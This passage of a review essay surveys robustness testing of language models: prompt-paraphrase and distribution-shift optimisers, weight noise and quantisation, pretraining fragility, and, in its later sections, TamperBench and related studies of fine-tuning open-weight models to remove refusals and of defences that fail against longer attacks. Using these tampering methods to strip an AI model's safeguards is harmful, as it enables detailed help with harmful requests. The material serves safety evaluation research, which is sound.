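Wan and colleagues tested TARE and a variant called ATARE on three reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Five older models answered the questions: GPT-3.5, two Gemini 1.5 models and two small Llama models. Either GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the paraphrases and revisions.

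The first of three baselines only asks the model to think step by step. The second, TextGrad, revises the prompt using a language model's written criticism. The third, Revolve, also uses changes in the responses over earlier rounds. The table gives average accuracy over the ten combinations of answering model and helper model.

| Task | Step by step | TextGrad | Revolve | TARE | ATARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
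| Object counting | 84.0 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 91.5 | 92.1 |
| Temporal sequences | 87.4 | 90.6 | 90.3 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 75.0 | 79.7 | 79.1 | 83.8 | 86.4 |
| GSM8K | 84.2 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 87.5 | 87.3 |

Across the four tasks, TARE beat TextGrad by an average of 2.6 points and ATARE by 3.6. Many of the individual gains are small for tests with only 100 questions, where a score of 90% has a standard error of 3 points. But neither method scored below TextGrad in any of the 40 comparisons.

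These figures are all for the final prompt exactly as the search returned it. Wan and colleagues conclude that their prompts stay accurate when paraphrased, but they don't report accuracy for paraphrases of the final prompts. Removing the inner search lowered accuracy in their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, so testing paraphrases seems to help find a better prompt. To show that the prompt is also more robust, they would need to test new paraphrases of each method's final prompt and compare the lowest scores.

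Kolbeinsson and colleagues measured the flip rate, the share of answers that change when a paraphrase replaces the prompt. Their prompt search gives equal weight to accuracy and a low flip rate. Compared with a search for accuracy alone, it reduced the flip rate in eight of nine combinations of model and task, but it also reduced accuracy in seven.

The largest change came when Llama-4 Maverick judged whether a patient's chart supported a request. The flip rate fell from 31% to 4%, and accuracy fell from 63% to 53%. At worst, every flip turns a right answer into a wrong one, so average accuracy over the paraphrases is at least the prompt's accuracy minus its flip rate. This lower bound rose from 32% to 49%, although the first prompt's true average may be well above 32%. The study used only 50 examples and three paraphrases per prompt, which is too few to show much about the worst case.

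### Smaller changes to sensitive parts

ATARE divides a prompt into parts and gives each a weight. The weight rises when paraphrases that change the part increase the loss. If Δ_j is the size of the change to part *j* and *w_j* is its weight, the neighbourhood contains the paraphrases for which

√(Σ_j (*w_j*Δ_j)²) ≤ ρ.

A part with a high weight can therefore change only a little. ATARE also edits such parts less often, choosing part *j* with probability proportional to (1/*w_j*)^β, where β is at least 1. Suppose the output format has weight 0.6, the reasoning step 0.3 and the persona 0.1. With β = 1, ATARE would edit the format 11% of the time, the reasoning step 22% and the persona 67%.

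Wan and colleagues' published prompts implement this idea more loosely. A language model sorts the parts into constraints, method and style, and the paraphrasing model then makes minimal, moderate or free changes to them. The counting assistant can become a "cheerful counter", but the instruction to answer with only a number has to stay.

This appears to remove the damaging changes from the perturbation set. If the model fails when the format rule is reworded, ATARE gives that rule more weight and then rewords it less. The worst-case loss can fall because the adversary has fewer options, even though the prompt is no better. Reducing the radius after a rejected round, which both versions of the method can do, has the same effect.

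Wan and colleagues argue that treating all parts of a prompt equally makes the search worse, because large edits to a core constraint will probably break the prompt's function, while equally large edits to the persona may be harmless. They say that changing constraints cautiously and the persona broadly speeds up the search and avoids over-editing fragile parts. ATARE still tests the constraints, but with small changes such as replacing "only" with "just".

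Their argument is sound when a paraphrase does damage by changing the task. For example, dropping the word "only" removes a condition, and no prompt should be expected to work after that. But the weights depend on the loss, which also rises when a faithful paraphrase confuses the model. In that case the objection is correct, and ATARE tests the prompt least where it is weakest. A tester can still use ATARE to find prompts, as long as the final comparison rewords every prompt equally thoroughly, including its constraints.

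### An adversary who changes the questions

Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, guards against a different adversary, who leaves the prompt's wording alone and changes the mix of questions. The goal is the instruction *v* that achieves

max over *v* of min over *Q* in *U* of the average score of *v* on questions drawn from *Q*,

where *U* contains the distributions of questions close to the original one.

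Suppose one prompt scores 90% on formal letters and 60% on chat messages, while another scores 74% on both. On an equal mix, the first prompt averages 75% and the second 74%. If the adversary can raise the share of chat messages to 60%, the first prompt falls to 72% and the second becomes the better choice. These figures don't measure how either prompt would perform if someone reworded it.

The search is over soft prompts, which here are lists of ten numbers. An open model, Vicuna, receives a transformed version of a list along with five worked examples and writes an instruction. ChatGPT then follows that instruction on 20 validation questions. A Gaussian process estimates the scores of untested soft prompts, using a kernel that combines how similar the lists are with how similar the resulting instructions are.

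Two details weaken the robust part of the method. First, the algorithm finds the adversary's best mix for the current soft prompt and uses it to choose the next soft prompt, although the worst mix may differ for each candidate. Second, it returns the instruction with the highest ordinary validation score, which would be the first prompt in the example above.

Li's extension of InstructZero raised average accuracy across 32 tasks from 71.9% to 75.6%. Accuracy went up on 18 tasks, stayed the same on eight and went down on six. Translation from English into three languages improved from 86.7% to 98.0%, while object counting fell from 48% to 38%. These are ordinary accuracies, not scores under the worst mix.

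Li also claims much larger gains on shifted data, including a rise from 61.3% to 85–90% in formal rewriting. But the paper's table of results by task lists 63% and 68% for formality, and most cells are blank in the table comparing ordinary and shifted data. The evidence that the method protects against shifts is therefore weak.

Other prompt optimisers have also had trouble with this kind of robustness. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples. On toxic-comment detection, the best of 36 prompts raised this accuracy by 1.9 points. If all 36 prompts had been no better than the original, picking the highest-scoring one would still have produced an average gain of 2.7 points by chance.

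On two other benchmarks, four prompts significantly helped the group that had started out worst. These gains were on Gemma 3 12B, and none carried over to GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B. A deployer who changes models should therefore expect to choose the prompt again.

### Comparison with StableOpt

| | StableOpt | TARE | DRO-InstructZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it searches | Points in a known domain | Prompts written by a language model | Lists of numbers that a language model turns into instructions |
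| What the adversary changes | The chosen point, by up to ε | The prompt's wording | The mix of questions or tasks |
| Main assumptions | Known kernel, limited roughness, known ε and dist | The sampled paraphrases keep the meaning and include the harmful ones | The Gaussian process predicts scores well, and *U* covers the real shifts |
| Guarantee | ε-regret of at most η with probability 1 − ξ, after enough tests | None for the whole neighbourhood | Li proves none |

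Like StableOpt, TARE has an inner and an outer search, but it treats measured losses as exact. If a bad paraphrase gets three questions right by luck, TARE counts it as safe, whereas StableOpt keeps a wide confidence interval around any point with so little data. TARE also compares the current prompt with only one revision per round, so it may never reach a much better prompt that is worded quite differently. However, it needs no kernel and can run on any model that accepts text.

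A deployer who has a short list of prompts and wants a guarantee can use Wang and Scarlett's elimination method, treating each prompt and its checked paraphrases as a group. Researchers already use bandit methods to choose prompts. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one, TRIPLE, which searches for the best prompt within a fixed testing budget. TRIPLE would need to use the max-min objective to protect against rewording.

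### Whether the best prompt stays the best

Repeating a test on a different sample of questions can change which prompt ranks first, even if no prompt is reworded. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts for each of two benchmarks, GSM8K and MMLU, on three small open-weight models. They repeated each ranking on five random subsets of 50, 100 or 200 questions.

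The ranking of prompts was often fairly stable across subsets of questions, but the best prompt changed. For Phi-3-mini on GSM8K, rankings from different 200-question subsets had an average Spearman correlation of 0.91, where 1 means an identical order, but two subsets had the same best prompt only 20% of the time. For Mistral-7B on MMLU, each of five 200-question subsets had a different best prompt.

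Du and colleagues tried choosing the prompt with the highest average score minus one standard error. When they tested the chosen prompts on a subset not used to choose them, this rule did better than choosing by average score alone in six of 18 settings, worse in four and the same in eight. Like GittinsEval's similar rule, it doesn't protect against rewording.

The winner changes mainly among prompts with similar averages, so picking the wrong one lowers nominal accuracy only slightly. A deployer can choose between these prompts by robustness, since Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that prompts with similar accuracy can have very different flip rates. To reduce testing, the deployer can first discard the clearly inferior prompts and test only the rest on paraphrases. If five of 20 prompts remain and each has ten paraphrases, this leaves 55 variants to test instead of 220, counting the original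 prompts. However, the discarded prompts may include the one with the best worst-case score, since a prompt can have a lower nominal score and still do best in the worst case, as model B does in the running example.

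## Weight changes without an attacker: noise, rounding and further training

Rounding and further training often change a model's weights after release, even without an attacker. Because weights are numbers, a tester can write any such change as θ + δ, where θ is the original weights and δ lists the change to each one. Unlike with a reworded prompt, the tester doesn't have to judge whether the meaning has stayed the same. The tester still has to decide how large δ may be, and a limit that looks equal for two models can be much harsher for one of them.

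### Four ways to limit the size of a change

The most direct way to limit δ is to cap its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The perturbation set then contains every change up to that length, including the most harmful one.

A tester can also add random noise. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight. In a model with *d* weights, this noise has a length of about 0.001√*d*, which is 32 for a billion weights and 84 for seven billion, so the same noise level makes a longer change in a larger model. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, instead scaled the noise to the spread of the weights' random initial values, which differs between layers.

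Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision, typically with 4 or 8 bits instead of 16. The tester's choice of bit count and rounding method determines δ. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) found that rounding Qwen3-32B to a 4-bit format gave weights with a cosine similarity of 0.9955 to the originals. This makes δ roughly a tenth as long as the weights.

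The last option is to train the model further by a fixed amount on stated data. The learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, then limits the change. Springer and colleagues held it constant in some experiments so that different models would change by similar amounts, though they do not formally justify this choice.

Users round weights and train models further, so bad results under these changes matter directly in practice. Testing with noise takes little compute and can stand in for changes that nobody can predict, but it mostly measures the average effect.

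### Equal limits can treat models unequally

Suppose a network has two layers with one weight each, and turns an input *x* into *b* · max(0, *ax*). Multiplying *a* by 10 and dividing *b* by 10 doesn't change any output, because only the product *ab* matters for positive inputs. Suppose also that the network fails when its output drops to half the correct value.

| Copy | *a* | *b* | *ab* | Shortest change that causes failure | Lowest *ab* after a change of length 0.1 |
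|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Rescaled | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |

With a limit of 0.1, an adversary can cut the rescaled copy's output to zero by setting *b* to zero, but can reduce the balanced copy's output by only 14%. Another model whose worst-case output is 0.5 would rank below the balanced copy and above the rescaled one, even though the two copies compute the same function.

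Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved a general version of this for networks built from the function max(0, *z*). Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α gives an equivalent copy of the network. If the loss (the error that training minimises) has any curvature around the trained weights, some value of α makes the copy's curvature as large as one likes. They point out that this can change how models rank on measures of sharpness, which describe how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights. *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) objects that rescaling can make a flat solution sharp but can't make every sharp one flat, because it does not alter the ratio between the curvatures of two weights in the same layer.

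Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can also have their weights rescaled without changing their output. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, notes that a Transformer's query and key matrices affect its output only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. The same holds for its value and output matrices, and for a pair of matrices in a common type of feed-forward layer. Kim rescales each pair until both matrices have the same length, which produces the same balanced copy whichever rescaled version one starts from. In the example, 10 and 0.1 become 1 and 1. A tester who balances every model before adding noise removes this unfairness, although finer rescalings, such as those of single units within a layer, are still possible.

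Another remedy is to make the noise proportional to the current size of each layer's weights. Reducing both weights by 5% lowers either copy's output to 0.90. Rounding is largely safe too, because common methods space the rounded values according to the size of the weights.

Proportional noise also has a loophole. Adding the same vector to every row of a model's last layer changes the scores of all possible next words equally, so their probabilities stay the same. But the shift can make the layer's weights arbitrarily large, and noise scaled to them grows too. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) proves that the same shift can push a sharpness-based robustness bound to infinity, and repairs the bound by taking its lowest value over all equivalent copies of the model.

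One can also measure a weight change by its effect on the model's outputs. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports that a sharpness measure of this kind is much more stable under rescaling than the ordinary one, though the practical estimate still shifts somewhat. Using such a measure to limit an adversary would be partly circular, because the adversary would be allowed only smaller weight changes on models whose outputs react more strongly to them.

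A fixed amount of further training doesn't avoid the problem either. Adam, a standard training method, moves every weight by about the same amount in its first step. If that amount is 0.05 and training pushes the output down, *ab* falls to 0.90 in the balanced copy and to 0.50 in the rescaled one. Kim tested this on a language model with 124 million weights by rescaling its matrix pairs partway through training. The rescaling hardly changed the model's loss at first, but after the same further training, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 3.78 higher than the unaltered model's. Rebalancing the pairs during training reduced the difference to at most 0.02. In runs without deliberate rescaling, rebalancing made almost no difference, so natural imbalances may be small. A tester who accepts weights from competing developers can't rely on imbalances being small, because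 a developer could improve its result on a fixed-radius test just by rebalancing its model.

### When longer pretraining makes a model fragile

Comparing saved copies from a single training run avoids much of this difficulty, since all the copies have the same architecture. Springer and colleagues did this with OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Its pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, covered 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They took copies from various points in pretraining and trained each to follow instructions, using the learning rate that worked best for each copy and averaging the results over three runs.

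Before instruction tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After both were tuned on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant, the 3-trillion-token copy was over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks and up to 3% worse at following instructions. Its results had dropped to the level of a copy pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. Someone who chose a copy to fine-tune by its nominal scores would have picked the wrong one.

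The effect did not appear in the 7B model, which has about seven billion weights, at any point up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. It is not known whether more pretraining would produce it, so the OLMo-1B result is no reason to prefer less-trained copies of larger models.

The OLMo-1B comparison also has a confounder: the learning rate fell during the run, so each copy stopped at a different rate. To remove it, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million weights from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added Gaussian noise and measured perplexity on ordinary web text. At any fixed noise level, the damage grew with the amount of pretraining. Perplexity after noise first fell with more pretraining, because the models improved faster than the damage grew, and then rose once the damage grew faster. The more noise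 they added, the earlier perplexity began to rise.

Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. Tuning the learning rate for each model helped in some cases, because smaller steps can offset the sensitivity of a model with more pretraining. But smaller steps can also prevent it from learning the new task. Even with tuned rates, the longest pretraining made web-text perplexity worse after fine-tuning on four of the datasets, and performance on the new task worse on two.

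Their theory explains the turning point for a simple network with two linear layers, each a *d* × *d* matrix. Pretraining learns strong features of the data first and weak ones later. Learning a feature of strength *s* lowers the ordinary loss by *s*², but it also gives the noise something new to damage. With noise of standard deviation γ, the expected loss after noise changes by at least

(2*d*γ² − *s*)*s*.

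Suppose 2*d*γ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 0.3 then lowers the ordinary loss by 0.09 and raises the loss after noise by at least 0.06. With more noise, more features are too weak for learning them to lower the loss after noise, so the turning point comes earlier.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that the learning-rate schedule causes the fragility under rounding that earlier work blamed on the quantity of training data. They examined open models with up to 32 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training. In one of them, SmolLM3, the damage from 4-bit rounding stayed fairly steady through about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then rose sharply when the developers lowered the rate. In the paper's own experiments, a model with 160 million weights suffered comparable damage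 whether training ended after 12 billion or 100 billion tokens.

Springer and colleagues trained their small models with a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that damage from rounding grows with the length of training under this schedule, so part of the apparent effect of more data could come from the schedule. But their evidence is about rounding and does not show that the schedule also explains the losses after instruction tuning.

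### Training a model to tolerate weight changes

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tried to prevent this fragility during pretraining. They used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which aims for the weights that achieve

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of *L*(θ + δ),

where *L* is the pretraining loss and ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. TARE's goal has the same form, with prompts in place of weights. SAM doesn't search the whole neighbourhood. At each step it moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates how to improve the model from there, and applies that improvement to the original weights.

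They continued training OLMo-2-1B on 50 billion more tokens, once with SAM and once with the standard method. The standard version then averaged 43.2 on a suite of benchmarks and the SAM version 42.9. Next, they trained both further on several datasets, matching the runs so that both versions learned the new material equally well, and measured how far each version's benchmark average fell below 43.2.

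| Later change | Reduction in loss of benchmark performance with SAM |
|---|---|
| Training on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Training on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Training on Tülu-3 (instructions) | 35% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 40% |

The version with the lower nominal score performed better after each of these changes, but not after training on MusicPile, a music dataset. Using SAM throughout training roughly doubles the computation. In smaller models, using it only for the last 10% of training kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the computation.

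Results from these smaller models are also evidence in the dispute about data that the amount may matter once training becomes extreme enough. The models have 60 million weights and were trained on up to 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 tokens per weight, compared with 625 in Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' longest run with 160 million weights. Damage from rounding grew markedly in the longest standard runs, even under the kind of schedule that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues favour.

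SAM may protect mainly against average weight changes, even though its formula describes a worst case. A small weight change δ raises the loss by about ½‖δ‖² times the curvature in the direction of δ. The average rise under random noise therefore depends on the average curvature over all directions, while the most damage an adversary can do depends on the highest curvature. Watts and colleagues expect SAM with small batches of data to reduce the average curvature.

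A random weight change can do far less damage than a worst-case change of the same length. Suppose a model has a million weights, with a curvature of 100 in one direction and zero in all the others. The average curvature is then 0.0001, and a typical random change has to be 1,000 times as long as the adversary's to do the same damage. SAM's good results under Gaussian noise are therefore weak evidence of robustness in the worst direction.

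### Random changes that improve a model

Noise does not always lower a score. Gan and Isola define solution density as the probability that a random weight change raises a model's score *s* on some task by at least *m*:

density(*m*) = P(*s*(θ + δ) ≥ *s*(θ) + *m*).

They measured it in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and found that it rose with model size at each margin they tried. The weight changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt performance on others. They conclude that large models are surrounded by a "thicket" of nearby specialists.

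Their method, RandOpt, uses this. It makes up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a model, keeps the 50 that do best on a small set of questions, and combines their answers by vote. It mostly matched or beat standard ways of training a model for a task. But some of the gain is superficial. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, 19.0 points of one model's result came from questions where the original model had the right answer in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong.

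In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains and then obtained similar ones without changing the weights. They added fixed random numbers to each copy's output scores, which made it favor some tokens over others at random. Selection and voting worked as before. The table gives accuracy for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, with 50 voters in each case. The last column shows a vote among random samples from the original model, with no selection.

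| Task | Original model | Random weight changes | Random output preferences | Plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (number puzzles) | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |

The column for weight changes uses 5,000 copies, while the one for output preferences uses only 1,000. When both methods used 5,000, their results were statistically indistinguishable for 22 of 28 model-task combinations. Dufour and colleagues conclude that varied answers, selection and voting are enough to explain the gains, but they don't rule out useful specialists near the original weights.

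Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, suggest that random changes work by drawing on abilities the model already has. They trained one vector per layer and added it to the model's internal activations on every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, the same gain as a standard fine-tuning method with about a hundred times as many trainable parameters.

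Gan and Isola's result means that the average score under noise can be a misleading measure of robustness. A large model may improve on the one task tested while getting worse on others, so the test should cover several tasks and report each separately. Their density also measures how often random changes help, which puts no limit on how much the worst change can hurt. A tester could draw 5,000 random changes and keep the lowest score instead of the highest. The sample would almost certainly include a disastrous change if one in a thousand were disastrous, but the chance would be only 0.5% if one in a million were. An adversary who can calculate which direction does the most damage might still find that rare change quickly.

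Dufour and colleagues' result weakens the inference from RandOpt's high scores that the weights around a large model are safe to disturb. Selection discards the bad copies, and voting hides the remaining copies' mistakes. Someone who downloads a single altered copy has neither protection. Averaging the altered copies' weights into one model gave 62.0% on MATH-500, slightly below the original's 63.3%. Gröger and colleagues' vectors also show that a small, well-chosen change can alter behaviour a great deal, which gives some reason to expect that some directions do unusual harm.

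### Rounding and changes in the ranking

Rounding often barely changes average scores. When Chen and colleagues rounded Qwen3-32B to 4 bits by the simplest method, its average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by 0.43 points. Most of that drop came from WinoGrande, where accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.5%. The other five scores each changed by less than half a point, and two of them rose.

The small size of the rounding errors does not fully explain this. Rounding disturbs trained weights and random, untrained weights by almost the same proportion, yet the error in the network's final internal state was 5.5 times larger with the untrained weights. Chen and colleagues found that in a trained model, the new error in each layer tends to point against the error from earlier layers, so the two partly cancel. When they reversed the direction of the new errors in the middle layers, the relative error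 at the end was 8.4 times larger. A model that tolerates rounding may therefore still be vulnerable to errors of similar size in a worse direction.

Even ordinary rounding changes many individual predictions. Qwen3-32B's most likely next token differed at 8–13% of positions, depending on the text. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found a similar pattern in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, which applied five rounding methods to each of ten models and compared the 50 rounded versions with the originals on 13 tests of social bias. On one test, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score had not changed significantly. These switches largely cancelled out, as did the changes under rewording.

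The changes did not cancel out for every group of people. In one rounded version, biased responses about men rose by 18.6%, and in another, biased responses about short people fell by 14.1%. Responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change if the model had been uncertain before rounding. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Rounding to 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the overall bias measures, while the 4-bit methods changed 9–13%.

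Rounding also changed which models looked best. On FMT10K, a test of bias in longer conversations, Hua and colleagues ranked the models from least to most biased, allowing ties where the difference was uncertain. After simple 4-bit rounding, Qwen 2.5 3B moved from fifth place to first, and LLaMA 3.2 1B fell from second to fourth. The original ranking would have misled a buyer who wanted the least biased model and planned to run it at 4 bits. This is one test and one rounding method, so it doesn't establish how often rounding changes rankings on accuracy or other scores.

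Some research suggests that rounding can make models more robust. In *Smaller = Weaker?*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian and uniform noise to the weights of code-writing models and found that the rounded versions generally withstood more noise. They divided the original's drop in score by the rounded version's drop, so a ratio above 1 favours the rounded version. But if noise takes an original model from 60% to 50% and its rounded version from 50% to 45%, the ratio is 2 even though the original still scores higher.

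A deployer who already knows which rounding method they will use can test every model in that form and rank the results. If other people will choose the method, each model and its rounded versions form a group. Hua and colleagues' ten models, with six versions of each, make 60 variants. Only 15 of these need sustained testing to find the model with the best worst case, according to the rule that Li, Wan and Hong proved for max-min selection. The list of common rounding methods is also short enough to test in full, unlike the set of possible paraphrases.

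## Weight changes made by an attacker

Someone who downloads a model's weights can change them, usually to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. The relevant score is then safety rather than accuracy. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the most damaging changes to 21 open-weight models. After the worst attack, every model answered harmful requests in detail. The worst-case scores are too close together to give much reason to prefer one model to another.

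### How TamperBench searches

TamperBench includes nine kinds of tampering. Six train the model on harmful examples, in some cases translated or combined with the wording of a jailbreak (a prompt meant to bypass refusals). Two train it on harmless text, since even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken refusals. The last alters the model's internal representation of a prompt without changing the weights.

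An automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings, such as learning rate and training length, for each model and each of the eight training attacks, for a total of 6,720 trials. The attack on internal representations used one fixed configuration because each run takes seven or eight times as much compute. A search might have found a worse result for that attack.

A judge model then rated the harmfulness of the answers to harmful prompts from 0 to 1 using StrongREJECT, which reflects whether the tested model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. A harmfulness of 0.9 corresponds to a safety score of 0.1, so max-min selection picks the model whose highest harmfulness is lowest.

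### Limiting the attacker by retained capability

An attacker has no reason to care how far the weights move, and a limit on distance can treat two copies of the same function differently. What the attacker needs is a model that is still useful. Hossain and colleagues therefore count an attack only if the altered model keeps at least 90% of its original accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. If *M* is that accuracy, the allowed weight changes are

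{δ : *M*(θ + δ) ≥ 0.9 *M*(θ)}.

This limit depends only on the model's answers, so rescaling the weights doesn't affect it.

Without the limit, the search can pick models that comply with everything but have lost most of their ability. The most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, on a test where guessing gives about 10%. Such a model would be little help to anyone planning an attack. Loosening the limit from 10% to 20% raised the measured harmfulness, especially for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B.

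The search maximised only harmfulness, and Hossain and colleagues applied the limit afterwards. Some of the 40 trials therefore produced models too damaged to count, and a search that also accounted for the limit might have found more harmful attacks within it.

MMLU-Pro is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by 10% or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming did too in 79–89% of cases. Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, showed no such relationship, and these scores would matter more to an attacker who wants help with biology.

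### When every candidate fails

Worst-case harmfulness exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models. For the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights, it ranged only from 0.86 to 0.90. The next table compares two pairs of models. One pair includes a model defended with CRL, which changes how a model represents harmful prompts.

| Model | Worst-case harmfulness | Average over malicious attacks |
|---|---|---|
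| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CRL | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The two Qwen models differ twice as much in the average as in the worst case. Hossain and colleagues treat the average as a sign of how much an attacker might need to search, but only the worst case matters once the search is finished.

The two Llama models can't be distinguished in either column. By the Hoeffding formula used earlier, telling 0.87 from 0.88 would take about 88,000 harmful prompts per model, even if the tester already knew the worst attack on each. The distinction would be of no use anyway, since both models comply. CRL did help against fine-tuning on harmless text, where average harmfulness was 0.26 with the defence and 0.35 without it. A developer therefore has a reason to choose CRL to guard against careless users, but not against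 determined attackers.

Some models seem safer only because they are less capable. Qwen3-0.6B-Base had a lower average harmfulness than Qwen3-8B-Base (0.76 against 0.84), but the two refused at similar rates after tampering. The smaller model's harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. In preliminary tests, larger models were no more resistant to tampering. Under one common type of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a harmfulness of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

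TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, looks like the best defence. It lowered the worst-case harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, to 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and more lenient marking raised the TAR model's score to 0.24.

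Max-min selection on safety alone would choose TAR over the undefended model, even though TAR is less than half as accurate. The capability limit doesn't prevent this because it is relative to each model's starting point. The limit is also hard to apply at scores as low as TAR's. Hossain and colleagues used 560 MMLU-Pro questions, so a 10% relative loss is about 25 questions for the undefended model but only ten for TAR, which is close to the standard error. A developer can avoid choosing such an inaccurate model by setting a minimum nominal accuracy before comparing worst cases.

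### How a weak search flatters a defence

Hossain and colleagues also tested defences against a deliberately weakened attack, limited to 64 training steps and data that was 2% harmful. They tuned each defence to resist the strongest version of this attack, then searched again for both weak and full-strength attacks. Under the weak attack, the tuning helped a defence called Booster reduce the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every defended model in this experiment reached a harmfulness of at least 0.82. A tester who ran only the weak search would have ranked the Booster model far ahead of models that are about equally easy to corrupt.

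Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, trace this problem to the way researchers design defences. They surveyed 15 and found that each one assumes a limited attacker. One family looks for the weights that achieve

min over θ of [max over δ in Δ of *A*(θ + δ) + λ*C*(θ)],

where *A* is the loss on safe and useful behaviour, *C* is the loss on ordinary tasks, λ sets the balance between them, and Δ is a limited set of changes to the weights or internal activations. This has the same max-min structure as sharpness-aware minimisation, and it has the same restriction: it can protect the model only against changes inside Δ. Other defences simulate a short attack, or try to make harmful training destroy the model's general abilities. After release, nothing stops an attacker from training for longer than the defender assumed.

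They tested six defences on four models at three learning rates, continuing the same harmful fine-tuning for three passes through the data. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. (These figures come from a different version of the StrongREJECT judge and different prompts, so they aren't comparable with TamperBench's.)

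One defence, VAA, kept the harmfulness of the Zephyr model below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model began with an accuracy of 0.425 on general tests, compared with 0.664 for undefended Zephyr. Each run used a single random seed. The attacks were also limited to three passes, so a longer attack might still succeed.

Whether an attack counts as successful can depend on the limit set on capability loss. With a defence called CTRAP, Zephyr's harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 at the highest learning rate, while its accuracy fell by 13%. The resulting model would be included under a 20% limit but not under a 10% limit.

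Other studies show the same gap between weak and strong searches. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers often say their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps or examples, but that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other teams attack them. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data looks more promising. Some models trained this way have withstood thousands of steps, though an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. TamperBench's results cover only defences based on refusal, so they don't show whether filtered models would break the tie.

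### OpenAI's tests before releasing gpt-oss

When models fail equally in the worst case, a developer must still decide whether that worst case is acceptable. OpenAI faced this decision before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company attacked its own model before releasing it.

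The researchers assumed that an attacker could train the model to stop refusing requests, and they confirmed this with an extra stage of training that reduced refusals to nearly 0% without harming the model's other abilities. They therefore needed to estimate how much dangerous work the model could do once it stopped refusing. To do this, they trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

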